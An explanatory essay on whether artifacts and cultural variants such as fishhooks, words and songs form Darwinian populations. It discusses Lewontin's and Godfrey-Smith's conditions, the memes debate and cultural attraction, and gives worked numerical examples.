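# Do Artifacts and Cultural Variants Form Darwinian Populations?

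## What makes a collection of things a Darwinian population

A Darwinian population is a collection of things that vary, differ in how much they reproduce partly because of that variation, and pass some of the variation to their offspring. Finches on an island form one, and so do bacteria in a dish. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and new changes arise among their descendants. Over many generations this process, which biologists call evolution by natural selection, can build structures as intricate as an eye without anyone planning them.

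Words, tools, recipes and laws also change gradually, and many of them suit their uses well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) of "certain favoured words in the struggle for existence" and called their survival natural selection, meaning it literally. Whether he was right depends on whether words, tools or institutions form Darwinian populations. Some may, while others may only appear to.

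### Lewontin's conditions and some fishhooks

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents' contributions to later generations correlate with those of their offspring (heredity).

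That last clause requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is more than selection needs. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Suppose that the tall members of one generation leave more offspring and that height runs in families, but that everyone in the next generation reproduces equally. The population has become taller, although nobody inherited a reproductive advantage. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents more than unrelated individuals.

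Fishhooks make a convenient test, because people often make them by looking at other fishhooks. Imagine a village with 100 bone hooks, 20 of them barbed and 80 plain. Before a barbed hook breaks or sinks, carvers use it as the model for three new ones, since it holds fish better and more people want one like it. A plain hook serves as the model for two. If every copy matches its model, the next round contains 60 barbed hooks and 160 plain ones, and the barbed share has risen from 20 to 27 percent. After four rounds it is 56 percent and after ten it is over 93. The general rule, which appears in Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014), is

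p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

where p is the present share of type A, p′ its share in the next round, and W_A and W_B the average numbers of copies that the two types leave. Here that gives 0.6 / 2.2, or 0.27.

Selection cannot change a population if any one of these conditions is missing. If every hook in a village has the same barb, no design can be favoured over another. If a barbed hook leaves as many copies as a plain one, the share of barbed hooks stays at 20 percent. And if carvers ignore the model and toss a coin to decide whether to add a barb, about half the new hooks will have one, however many copies the old barbed hooks inspired.

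A population may meet all three conditions and still not change. Suppose barbs are hard to carve, so that of the 60 hooks modelled on barbed ones, 16 come out plain. The village now has 44 barbed hooks and 176 plain ones, and the barbed share is 20 percent again. The hooks vary, barbed hooks leave more copies, and a copy of a barbed hook is far more likely to have a barb than a copy of a plain one. But copying errors in one direction have cancelled the gain from selection. Godfrey-Smith works through several cases of this type, one of them due to the philosopher Robert Brandon, and concludes that the three-part recipe is an approximation. This qualification matters a good deal for fishhooks, because human mistakes and improvements so often go in one direction. George Price's equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of such copying biases.

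Carvers also do not work in synchronised generations, so how fast hooks are copied can matter as much as how many copies are made. Godfrey-Smith compares two types whose members all split in two, one type every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, but the fast type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slow one by about 1.41. For hooks, too, copies per year can be a better measure than copies per hook.

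Lewontin's list does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he expressly allowed that the parent-offspring correlation might come from culture. The list does not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Nor does it require living things. Lewontin cites experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues watched RNA molecules evolve in a tube. The RNA, like a fishhook, could not copy itself unaided, so the experimenters supplied a copying enzyme and raw materials. When they added a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0; without the substance, both doubled every minute.

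Sorting alone does not make a collection of things a Darwinian population. When disease kills one type faster than another, the proportions shift, but the process is incomplete until individuals reproduce. Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains that trial-and-error learning also falls short, because a successful action does not itself produce further actions. Instead, the brain registers the good result and generates a similar action later. Much of what people loosely call selection in culture also lacks reproduction. When an editor picks one draft out of six, or a shop drops the knives that do not sell, the drafts and knives have not yet reproduced.

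### Populations first, and better and worse examples of them

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) turned Lewontin's conditions into a more graded account, the one that works best for culture. It starts by defining a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. Each thing in the collection then counts as a Darwinian individual. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance what the basic units of culture are. They first look for a collection with this capacity and then identify its members.

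The members of a Darwinian population must at least reproduce. On Godfrey-Smith's analysis, reproduction means that a new individual comes into existence mainly because of particular earlier individuals of broadly the same kind. This excludes growth, things that appear without definite parents, and an animal's production of waste or artifacts. So a person who carves a bone hook is not its parent, but an earlier hook might be, even though it contributes no bone to the new one. Retroviruses such as HIV show that a parent need not contribute material. The infected cell makes the whole of each new virus particle, and except by accident no part of the old particle ends up in it, yet retroviruses still evolve. They also show that a thing can reproduce with machinery that is not its own, which Godfrey-Smith calls scaffolded reproduction.

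The members must also affect one another's reproduction. Hooks from six continents in a museum drawer are not a Darwinian population, because the fate of one has no effect on how many copies another leaves. Real boundaries are seldom so clear. Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, describes a chain in which A affects the reproduction of B, B that of C, and C that of D, while A and D never meet. Stencel proposes identifying which others affect each individual's reproduction instead of drawing a single outer boundary. Villages along a coast that each borrow from their neighbours pose the same problem, and the same solution can be applied.

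Godfrey-Smith's minimal concept of a Darwinian population requires only variation that affects reproduction, some of it heritable. Many things meet these conditions but will never evolve much. Kim Sterelny, in the reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives the example of the cells of a worker ant. They interact and divide, daughter cells resemble their mothers, and some mutations make a cell divide more, but the cells have very little potential for change. Paradigm cases also have the features that let selection build complex adaptations, while marginal cases meet the minimal conditions weakly or in part. There is no sharp line between the two, and a population can move from one towards the other.

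The difference between a paradigm case and a poor one is easiest to see in how selection creates new things, even though it only favours what already exists. *Evolution and Natural Selection* argues that selection does this by multiplying the places where the next improvement can occur. Suppose a notch for tying on bait turns up by accident once in a thousand copies, and is useful only on a barbed hook. In the first round, 20 barbed hooks yield 60 copies, and the chance of a notched one is about 6 percent. Three rounds later, 540 barbed hooks yield 1,620 copies, and the village can expect one or two with notches. Selection has made notched, barbed hooks likely by making barbs common, and a paradigm population can repeat this step many times.

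### Five measures

Godfrey-Smith proposed a set of measures for how good an example of a Darwinian population a collection is. Five of them matter most for culture. The definitions here follow Abrantes's *Culture and Transitions in Individuality* and the reviews by Dennett and colleagues.

| Measure | What it tracks | For fishhooks |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of heredity | How closely offspring resemble their parents | How often a copy keeps the barb, curve and thickness of its model |
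| V, abundance of variation | How much the members differ | How many shapes are in use |
| α (alpha), competition over reproduction | How far one member's success lowers another's, from 0 to 1 | Whether copying one hook means not copying another |
| C, smoothness of the fitness landscape | Whether small changes make small differences to fitness | Whether a slightly longer barb works slightly better or worse |
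| S, dependence of success on a thing's own character | Whether differences in reproduction come from intrinsic properties | Whether carvers choose a hook for its shape or for its owner |

Daniel Dennett observes in the same reviews that when H is very low, "adaptations cannot accumulate faster than they dissipate". If a design has twenty features and each survives copying 95 percent of the time, all twenty survive in about 36 percent of copies. The hook would then have to be copied nearly three times, on average, to produce one copy with all its features. The fidelity needed depends on how strongly selection favours the design, so no single threshold applies to every case.

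C describes how smooth the fitness landscape is. This landscape is a map of all possible designs, with similar designs side by side and height representing fitness. On a smooth landscape, a population can climb by small steps. On a rugged one, nearly every small step leads down, so the population stays on whatever minor peak it reached first. Door keys have a rugged landscape, since filing a little off one tooth usually produces a key that opens nothing. A locksmith can avoid this problem by redesigning the lock and key together, but the new design is then due mainly to the locksmith's reasoning and very little to selection among keys.

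A low S is harder to notice, because the population may be changing fast. If everyone copies the chief's hook, its shape will spread through the village in a season, whether or not it is a good one. Human body cells are similar, since Dennett notes that an egg cell and a skin cell differ in reproductive prospects because of their location, not anything intrinsic. Where success depends on such external factors, selection is nearly random, and biologists speak of drift. Fitness can mean either the number of offspring a thing actually leaves or its tendency to leave them, so something with an equal chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected fitness of five. A mediocre hook with a famous owner may have high fitness in the first sense but no special tendency of its own to be copied. Such cases are rarely pure, though, because the owner may have become chief by catching more fish with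 that hook.

The role of competition (α) is somewhat disputed. Lewontin's bacteria evolve in surplus broth even though they hardly compete, so competition cannot be part of the minimal concept. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (Matthewson 2015) follows Godfrey-Smith in treating it as a core attribute of the paradigm cases. These positions are compatible because the first concerns what selection requires, while the second concerns the populations in which it works most typically. How much cultural variants compete is an empirical matter and varies from case to case. A village that drives on the left cannot also drive on the right, but a person who learns one language can still learn a second.

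### People with culture, or culture by itself

"Culture evolves by natural selection" can mean two things. The first is that people form the population and culture is among the traits they inherit. If parents teach their children to boil drinking water, and those children more often live to have children of their own, the habit spreads because the families that practise it grow. Reproduction here is ordinary birth, but parents pass on the habit by teaching instead of through genes. Godfrey-Smith, whom Abrantes quotes, regards this as an ordinary use of the theory of natural selection.

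The habits themselves can also be treated as the population. Godfrey-Smith describes this, in words that Dennett and colleagues reproduce, as the idea of "cultural variants as making up their own Darwinian population". A habit then reproduces when somebody learns it from somebody else, and human births do not count. Counting habits can give a very different result from counting people. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy has no children, so among people the trait has a fitness of zero. But if he trains thirty novices who also keep the vow, the practice has left thirty copies. The results differ because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people learn from peers and authority figures as well as from their parents.

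The phrase "cultural parents" can blur the distinction. In *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, for instance, it refers to the people from whom someone learns a norm, but if the population consists of habits, a parent has to be an earlier instance of the habit. Abrantes describes how either reading can also apply at a higher level, where the population consists of groups of people with different customs or of bundles of variants such as forms of political organisation.

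The distinction between the two readings also explains an apparent change in Lewontin's view. In 1970, Lewontin said that cultural inheritance would serve as well as genetic inheritance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Joseph Fracchia denied in 1999 that cultural change contains anything analogous to reproduction or natural selection. These claims are compatible because the first concerned organisms that inherit culturally, while the second concerned culture as something that itself evolves. From here on, this report addresses the harder question of whether cultural variants and artifacts themselves form Darwinian populations.

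A cultural variant is one of several alternative ideas, techniques, words or practices that people learn from one another. A person can have or lack a particular variant, such as the ability to make a Cornish pasty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confusing variants like this with a whole culture, such as "Cornish culture", often causes trouble. An artifact is a made object, such as a tool or a program, and its design is the pattern that several such objects can share. Sources classify artifacts differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists them among cultural traits, while *What are cultural attractors?* separates variants in the mind from the artifacts and institutions that express them.

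It is worth counting hooks, designs and carvers separately, because their numbers can differ and change independently. The village might have 100 hooks, two designs and eleven people who know how to carve them. A storm could sink ninety hooks without affecting the carvers' knowledge, and an epidemic could kill most of the carvers without affecting the hooks. Anyone who says that "the fishhook" evolved by natural selection needs to specify which of these was reproducing.

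### What depends on the answer

If cultural variants form Darwinian populations, fitness is one of three terms from biology that apply to them literally. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains what this requires, using an imaginary tradition of singers. There must be an earlier set of singers, a later set, and links showing who influenced whom. An earlier singer's cultural fitness is then the number of links from that singer to later ones. Without such links, calling a song "fit" means only that it caught on.

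The meaning of "adaptation" also changes. A hook may suit its fish because carvers reasoned well about fish, or because people over many generations more often copied the hooks that caught more. Only the second process produces adaptation in the biologist's sense. It is also the more surprising explanation, since it allows a design to be better than any of its makers could explain. The third term, "unit of selection", means the thing that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences. If designs are units of selection, a design can spread because it has features that get it copied, even if it doesn't benefit its users. Otherwise, its spread must be explained by what people want, know and impose on each other.

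Cultural evolution could still be studied even if artifacts and cultural variants did not form Darwinian populations. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, separates cultural evolutionary thinking, which studies how individual learning adds up across a society over time, from the narrower "cultural Darwinism", which sees the change as a Darwinian process. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, likewise describes models that track the frequencies of cultural items without assuming natural selection among them. Those frequencies change constantly, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "is not enough to show that culture evolves"; the change must also occur through the right mechanism.

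Several doubts about the mechanism come up repeatedly. People copy inexactly. Someone who learns a song hears a performance, interprets it and later produces another. Nettle stresses that no physical copy passes between the two, so H may be too low for small improvements to last. People also alter what they learn on purpose and in consistent directions. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, so such changes do not by themselves rule out a Darwinian population, but the more the carvers' own improvements account for the hook, the less is left for selection to explain. Learners may also blend what they hear. If someone listens to five singers and settles on an average of all five, this reduces the variation that selection needs.

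The last doubt is whether cultural variants have parents. Godfrey-Smith's example, quoted by Dennett and colleagues, is a person who starts playing a turntable as a musical instrument and is copied by a few people who see or hear it. Godfrey-Smith stops short of calling the first performance the parent of the others, saying only that "something close to this is true". How close the relation must be to parenthood matters, because if a practice has no identifiable parents, nobody can count its offspring, and its fitness cannot be a number of copies.

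## Memes and the demand for faithful copying

Memetics treats cultural variants as memes, units that people pass on by imitation and that undergo natural selection much as genes do. Dawkins (1976) coined the word in *The Selfish Gene* and gave tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches as examples. He argues that natural selection always works on replicators, things that keep their structure through many generations of accurate copying. DNA, in his view, is just the replicator that prevails on Earth. If people copy some ideas and techniques faithfully enough, these are also replicators and therefore units of selection. A cultural trait may then have spread "simply because it is advantageous to itself", whatever it does for the people who carry it. Dawkins suggests that the idea of hellfire lasts because it frightens people so deeply, and that priests did not have to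 design it.

His best non-human example comes close to meeting the argument's requirements. P. F. Jenkins studied a bird called the saddleback on an island off New Zealand, where the males shared about nine distinct songs. Young males learned songs from neighbours, not from their fathers. Errors were rare, and when a bird did get a song wrong, the new version stayed stable for years while younger birds copied it accurately.

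Dawkins's notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* describe a copying error in a song. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". The wrong version may spread because the *s* and *k* of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who doesn't know the words can pick it up from a single singer among twenty. Nobody has to prefer the error or gain anything by it. Dawkins proposes an experiment in which a few people start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" and wait to see if it catches on. "Britannia, rule the waves" is a less clear example of selection. It often becomes "Britannia rules the waves", partly because of another loud *s* and partly because a statement is easier to understand than a command. People who hear the right words and sing the wrong ones are altering the line, which is different from selection between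 two versions of it.

The philosopher David Hull thought that the term "units of selection" conflated two roles. Godfrey-Smith (2000) explains in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that Hull's replicators pass on their structure largely intact, while his interactors deal with the environment as cohesive wholes and so affect which replicators leave more copies. When dark moths survive better than pale ones, the genes are replicators and the moths are interactors. For fishhooks, the carver's know-how might be the replicator and the hook in the water the interactor. Dawkins made a similar distinction but treated the organism as a mere "vehicle" for its genes, whereas Hull gave both roles equal weight. Hull later used these roles in an account of how science changes.

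### Whether memes have interests

Later memeticists relied more on the idea that memes benefit themselves. Blackmore, in *The meme's eye view*, argues that replicators are the ultimate beneficiaries of any evolutionary process, so a new replicator brings a new set of interests. Dennett also calls the meme the ultimate beneficiary, but offers this as a point of view for comparing explanations, not as "a bold empirical claim". People can still devise cultural items and spread them on purpose.

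This step adds less than it seems to. Godfrey-Smith accepts that some things survive and multiply because of selection, but sees no further fact about who "ultimately" benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that one can describe a scientific theory's spread as the victory of a selfish meme, or as the result of scientists preferring simple theories that predict well. Both descriptions fit the same events, and the scientists seem fooled in the first only because of its metaphor.

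The metaphor can also lead to wrong predictions. In the 2011 exchange among Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith borrows a model from Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli with two types of helper, A and B. Each gives up some fitness to help its neighbours, but A's neighbours are always B's and B's are always A's, so neither type ever helps its own. Both types spread anyway, because those who don't help meet only each other. Someone looking for a selfish entity that benefits from its own helpfulness would find none, and might expect helping to die out. The biologist David Queller answers that imagining genes as agents usually gives the right prediction quickly, and that a full model can check it. That is a good defence of the metaphor as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that genes or memes literally have interests. Without the metaphor, the claim is that some variants spread because they have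 features that get people to copy them.

### Whether selection needs replicators

Many writers still treat replication as a basic requirement for Darwinian evolution. Buskes (2013), in *Darwinism Extended*, lists variation, selection and replication, and uses the solar system as an example of sorting without replication. Bodies with unstable orbits crashed or flew off into space, but this produced nothing complex and functional, because planets don't have offspring. The example doesn't show how exact reproduction must be.

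Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution can occur even when every individual is unique. Suppose a village has four hooks, with barbs of 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres. Carvers use each of the two longer-barbed hooks as the model for three new ones, and each of the others as the model for one. Every new barb is a little longer or shorter than its model, but the errors average zero. The average barb length rises from 3.5 millimetres to 4, although no new hook matches an old one. Lewontin's later conditions require no closer resemblance than this.

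Dennett objects, in Dennett and colleagues, that such stories may work only because nobody examines the mechanism behind them. Tall parents tend to have tall children even though no child is a copy of either parent. But this resemblance depends on genes, which are replicators. He asks for a sketch, however imaginary, of a mechanism that produces reliable heredity with "clearly no replicator lurking". He adds that defenders of replicators could accept a few marginal cases without them, since Godfrey-Smith himself insists that evolution comes in degrees.

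A mechanism of this sort had been in print for nine years. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, imagine a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, say the best hook-carver. Most learners do worse than the master, typically by an amount *d*, because a skill is hard to pick up by watching. But their attempts also scatter, to an extent *b*, and a few of them do better than the master through luck or a useful mistake. In the next round everyone copies the new best carver. With *N* learners, and a particular bell-like but lopsided curve for the scatter, the average skill changes each round by

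−*d* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *d* is 10 points and *b* is 2, a village of 100 learners gains about 0.4 points a round and a village of 50 loses about 1. The break-even point is 84. The chance that anyone copies the master exactly is zero, yet skill can accumulate for as long as the village is big enough.

A population improves more easily when learners' mistakes are scattered. If everyone misunderstood the master in the same way, *b* would be tiny and only an enormous population could make progress. Henrich has used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology over the last 8,000 years, after their population suddenly shrank. The result depends on learners being able to tell who is best and get close enough to watch. A memeticist might suspect that smaller pieces of the skill, such as the angle of a cut, pass on exactly. Perhaps they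 do, but the arithmetic works even if they don't, which is what Dennett wanted to see.

Henrich and Boyd have another model that shows how a population can preserve an idea that its members keep getting wrong. There are two possible ideas, and a learner who watches someone mistakes one for the other a fifth of the time. If 90 percent of people hold the first idea and each newcomer learns from one person, only 74 percent hold it in the next round and 64 percent in the one after. Soon the population is split evenly. Now let each newcomer watch ten people and adopt whichever idea seems more common. The chance of reading any one person as holding the first idea is

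*p* = *q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)*u*

where *q* is the share of people who hold it and *u* is the error rate. Here that is still 0.74, but the chance that most of the ten seem to hold it, with a coin toss for ties, is 94 percent. The majority corrects the mistakes. Even if everybody starts with the same idea, only about 2 percent of newcomers end up with the wrong one.

Conformity also works against improvements while they are rare. Suppose that 10 percent of people hold a better idea and that newcomers are more likely to watch successful people. If the idea makes its holders twice as successful, then under the formula it rises from 10 percent to 11 in one round and keeps spreading. If it makes them only 20 percent more successful, it drops to about 7 percent. Genes are copied so accurately that selection can build on far smaller advantages. Henrich and Boyd concede that only fairly strong selection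 can overcome these forces, but they think cultural selection usually is strong, since new practices often spread within decades. Cultural populations like this one can therefore adapt, though they would miss many of the small improvements on which complex adaptations depend.

Life may have started without replicators. *Selection without replicators*, by Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave, argues that genes developed from long-lived, interacting molecules before any replicators existed. Dennett agrees that some things persisted and grew better than others before there was any true copying. If selection required accurate copying, it would be hard to see how selection could have produced the machinery for accurate copying. Selection does not require replicators, though they probably made evolution much more powerful once they arrived, and Godfrey-Smith suspects that they mattered especially early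 on.

### Whether people copy faithfully enough

Memes might still be replicators, even if selection may not require replicators. Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" because scientists change an idea almost every time they pass it on. He had twisted the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers, changed their emphasis and mixed them with other people's. He replied first that perhaps ideas blend only on the surface, just as skin colour seems to blend in children although the many genes behind it stay separate. His second reply was that one can choose the unit to suit the copying. Biologists all understand Darwin's theory a little differently, so the meme is whatever their versions have in common, and the differences are "by definition, not part of the meme".

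The second reply counts too much as faithful copying. People who agree have an idea in common, however they came to agree. Two carvers on different continents who each discover that a barb holds a fish share an idea, though neither copied it. By 1989 Dawkins was calling his designs on human culture "modest almost to vanishing point" and said he was unsure whether culture could support a Darwinian process at all. His main aim had been to show that genes were not the only possible replicators.

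Copying evidently takes more than resemblance and some causal connection. Godfrey-Smith points out that if these were enough, human thumbs would be replicators, since parents with thumbs produce children with similar thumbs. Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, set out a stricter test in *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000). For B to be a replica of A, A must help to cause B, B must be like A in the relevant respects, and the process that makes B must get the information that makes them alike from A. Thumbs fail the last condition, since a parent who has lost a thumb still has children with two. DNA meets it because the cell reads the order of the bases off the old strand.

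Sperber used a drawing game to show why this matters. One person sees a meaningless scribble and draws it from memory, a second person does the same with the first person's drawing, and so on down a line. Each person has to get the shape from the drawing they saw, so they are really copying, but they copy poorly, and the errors accumulate until the last scribble looks little like the first. If the line starts with a familiar figure such as a five-pointed star, the last drawing is still a star. The star is stable because each person recognises it and draws one the way they already know how, largely without copying the drawing they saw, so a wobbly line in one drawing has no effect on the next.

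A good deal of culture may be like the star. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who eats a friend's Victoria sponge, enjoys it and then bakes one from a recipe they already knew. The second cake resembles the first and would not exist without it, but no recipe passed between the two cooks. Scott Atran's *The Trouble with Memes* (2001) goes further and calls high-fidelity transmission of culture "the exception, not the rule". If that is right, a tradition's stability over centuries is not enough on its own to be good evidence for memes.

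Some cases combine features of the scribble and the star. Someone writing down a stranger's telephone number already knows what a 7 looks like, so a smudged 7 does no harm, but the order of the digits can come only from the source. Spelling, musical notation and counted knitting patterns also combine prior knowledge with information from the source, and all of them can preserve long, arbitrary sequences. Sperber's test therefore rules out many supposed memes, but not all of them.

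Selection can act even on the stars if there is more than one familiar figure. Henrich and Boyd model a belief that can take any value between 0 and 1, where learners pull whatever they observe strongly towards one end or the other. They suggest the example of crop-sharing contracts in Illinois, nearly all of which give the landowner either half the crop or two thirds, perhaps because people find simple ratios easier to remember than, say, 1.38 to 3.13. In the model, the in-between values quickly disappear, leaving two clusters. If people are slightly more likely to learn from those with the higher value, that small preference decides which cluster takes over. In a simulation with 200 people, the pull on each observation was ten times as strong as the preference, and the population still behaved almost exactly as if it contained two competing replicators. So the pull towards familiar forms,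 which Sperber calls cultural attraction, can create distinct variants for selection to work on, as long as there is more than one such form.

Memeticists have responded to Sperber in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett's later work (2017) defines memes more loosely, as ways of doing or making something that people pick up by perception, and requires only that the results resemble each other closely enough for improvements to accumulate. This keeps the word "meme" but drops most of what made replicators distinctive. The other response is to say that some cultural variants are memes and others are not, and to study how each kind changes. This seems better, because researchers can then examine particular cases instead of arguing about definitions.

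### A child whose genes passed through a computer

Part of the disagreement concerns what has to pass from parent to offspring. Dennett (in Dennett and colleagues) imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A program shuffles the two sequences as sperm and egg production would and combines them into a new one. Technicians then build that DNA and put it into a human egg, which develops into a boy called Hal. No molecule of Herb's or Alice's DNA reaches him. Hal is still the couple's child, unlike Swamp Infant, who is genetically identical to him only by coincidence. Dennett concludes that what matters in reproduction is the transmission of information.

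Godfrey-Smith agrees that Hal is the child of Herb and Alice, though he would also count the woman who provided the egg as a parent. He compares the case to retroviruses, whose genes go from RNA to DNA and back again. But he thinks what matters is "the re-creation of structure in a new generation". In Hal's case, a computer carries out part of that process. A computer could also blend pictures of Herb's and Alice's faces and build a robot with the resulting face, but that would not show that faces are made of information.

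This baffles Dennett, because he takes information transmission to be the re-creation of a sender's structure at the receiving end. If an enemy learns the design of a submarine, a spy may have carried blueprints, sent Morse code or memorised the plans, and we can know that the design got out without knowing how. Godfrey-Smith replies that the spy might instead smuggle out one crucial part, from which a clever engineer could work out the rest. The enemy would then re-create the structure even though no message ever contained the design. The part does carry information about the submarine in a weak sense, but clouds carry information about rain in the same sense, and they are not messages.

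This dispute has some practical importance for culture. A carver who finds a strange hook on the beach and works out how to make it is in the engineer's position, as is an apprentice who watches a master's hands. A lot of ordinary learning like this would not transmit memes if memes were encoded messages, but it can count as reproduction if reproduction is the re-creation of structure, with the earlier thing playing the right causal role. The two views also count differently. Dennett holds that a tune in someone's head and the same tune on paper carry one abstract item, while Godfrey-Smith treats the members of a Darwinian population as particular material things, so he counts two objects that resemble each other. His approach is suited to measuring fitness because it makes clear what to count.

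Godfrey-Smith and Dennett come closest to agreeing on small, simple items. Godfrey-Smith accepts that prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way, reproduce without handing on any material. Dennett argues that one person's behaviour can similarly induce a disposition in another, and that words are the best example. The first time a child hears a new word, it is only a distinctive sound. The second time it is familiar, and the third time it comes with a recognisable context, which may be enough for the child to start using it. Other speakers then correct the child's pronunciation and usage. Words also share the telephone number's advantage, since the child already knows the sounds of the language and needs to learn only their order and use from other people. Unlike genes, words have a variable number of parents, which in Dennett's example are three utterances.

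Dennett expects memes to be most useful for explaining words and other simple units, and the earliest stages of culture, and less useful for large, organised bodies of ideas such as religions and scientific theories. He also classes memes with viruses as cases of scaffolded reproduction. This need not count against memes, since Godfrey-Smith regards HIV as a paradigm case of something that evolves.

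A cultural variant that fails as a replicator may still be a reproducer, which has offspring that resemble it but aren't exact copies. Queller suggests calling organisms "loose but good-enough replicators", but Godfrey-Smith objects that a child of two different parents can't be a continuation of both. Reproduction makes something new, and two or more parents can make it jointly. Human beings reproduce this way and still form a Darwinian population. Fishhooks can also count as reproducers even if the copies are rough, as long as carvers who study a barbed hook make barbs more often than carvers who study a plain one.

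## Rebuilding instead of copying

A carver who studies a plain hook may still make a barbed one, because anyone who has lost enough fish can work out what a barb is for. If every carver does this, barbed hooks will stay common for centuries, whichever hooks people study. Sperber and several colleagues think a lot of culture lasts this way, like the star in the drawing game. Learners use what they see and hear to build their own versions, and cultural attraction draws these versions towards similar forms.

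*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. If students only copied, the error would pass into their notes and from there into other people's, like a mutation. But a student who knows the word writes it correctly, so the error disappears after one step.

Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares cultural transmission to a faulty photocopier that makes every page a little darker. Copies of copies eventually turn black, and from then on each copy matches its original perfectly. Someone who first saw the machine then would think it worked. Similarly, people may pass on a tradition accurately only because it already has the form they would give to almost anything.

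Many things are partly copied and partly rebuilt. A child learning the word "dog" can hear and imitate the sound, but nobody can observe the meaning. When an adult calls a terrier a nice dog, the child has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. How closely people copy also depends on their purpose. A child who wants to tie her shoes does best to follow every step, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start.

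Human colour vision, for example, pulls people who learn the word "red" towards the same idea of it. They disagree about where red ends, but they largely agree about which shade is the best example. One region of red stands out to human vision, and children's idea of the word drifts towards that region rather than settling on the first red thing they see or an average of all of them. Colour vision gives no such help with "crimson" and "indigo", so people understand those words in more varied ways, unless something like indigo-dyed cloth provides a local standard.

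These pulls, or factors of attraction, can also lie outside the mind. *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber 2024) gives the example of dry stone walls. Builders cannot learn the craft by imitation and instruction alone, because every stone poses a new problem, but gravity and the shapes of the stones push them towards the same technique. Fish influence the design of hooks in a similar way. Claidière and colleagues accept that trial and error helped to shape hooks, but think people's ability to imagine how a new hook would work was at least as important.

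Henrich and Boyd showed with a model that copying the majority can also keep a tradition stable when individuals make many errors. But conformity preserves whatever is already common, while attraction favours particular forms however common they are. If a whole village came to regard brick red as the best example of red, conformity alone would preserve that choice, but colour vision would draw the next generation back towards the usual shade.

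### Four nested frames

Claidière and colleagues adapt a diagram of Godfrey-Smith's to distinguish four ways of explaining change, each a special case of the one before. The populational frame treats a system as a collection of fairly independent items of different types, and the frequencies of these types can change. Umbrellas in a busy street fit this frame, since some are open and some are shut. The evolutionary frame applies if earlier frequencies largely explain later ones. Umbrellas don't fit this frame, because the number open at noon depends on the rain and not on how many were open at eleven. The selectional frame adds reproduction, variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The replicative frame also requires heredity to work by replication, as it does with genes.

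Memetics places culture in the replicative frame, and most mathematical models of culture belong to the selectional one. Claidière and colleagues place culture as a whole in the evolutionary frame and only parts of it in the selectional frame. They are willing to call all four frames Darwinian, but only the selectional and replicative frames describe Darwinian populations. If they are right, many cultural things have histories in which each stage develops from the last, yet do not form Darwinian populations.

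### Counting what each item causes

An evolutionary causal matrix is a table with a row for each type of item now and a column for each type at the next step. Each cell shows how many items of the column's type one item of the row's type adds on average. Claidière and colleagues offer it as an aid to thinking, not a finished model. Their main example is the word "data", borrowed from Latin. "Dar-ta" is closer to the Latin, but "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better, so people who mostly hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", while the reverse is rare.

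| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| From each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| From each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

To find the next step, multiply each cell by the number of items in its row, then add up each column. The share of type Y is its column total divided by the total for all columns:

share of Y = Σ_X n_X I_XY / Σ_Z Σ_X n_X I_XZ

where n_X is the present number of items of type X, I_XY is the number of Ys that each X adds, and Z runs over all the types.

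Suppose that 999 utterances out of 1,000 are "dar-ta" and one is "day-ta". The next step has about 4,995 utterances of "dar-ta" (999 × 5, plus 0.1) and 4,001 of "day-ta" (999 × 4, plus 5). "Day-ta" has therefore risen from 0.1 percent of utterances to 44 percent. It rises to 61 and then 70 percent in the next two steps, and settles at 86 percent within 40 steps.

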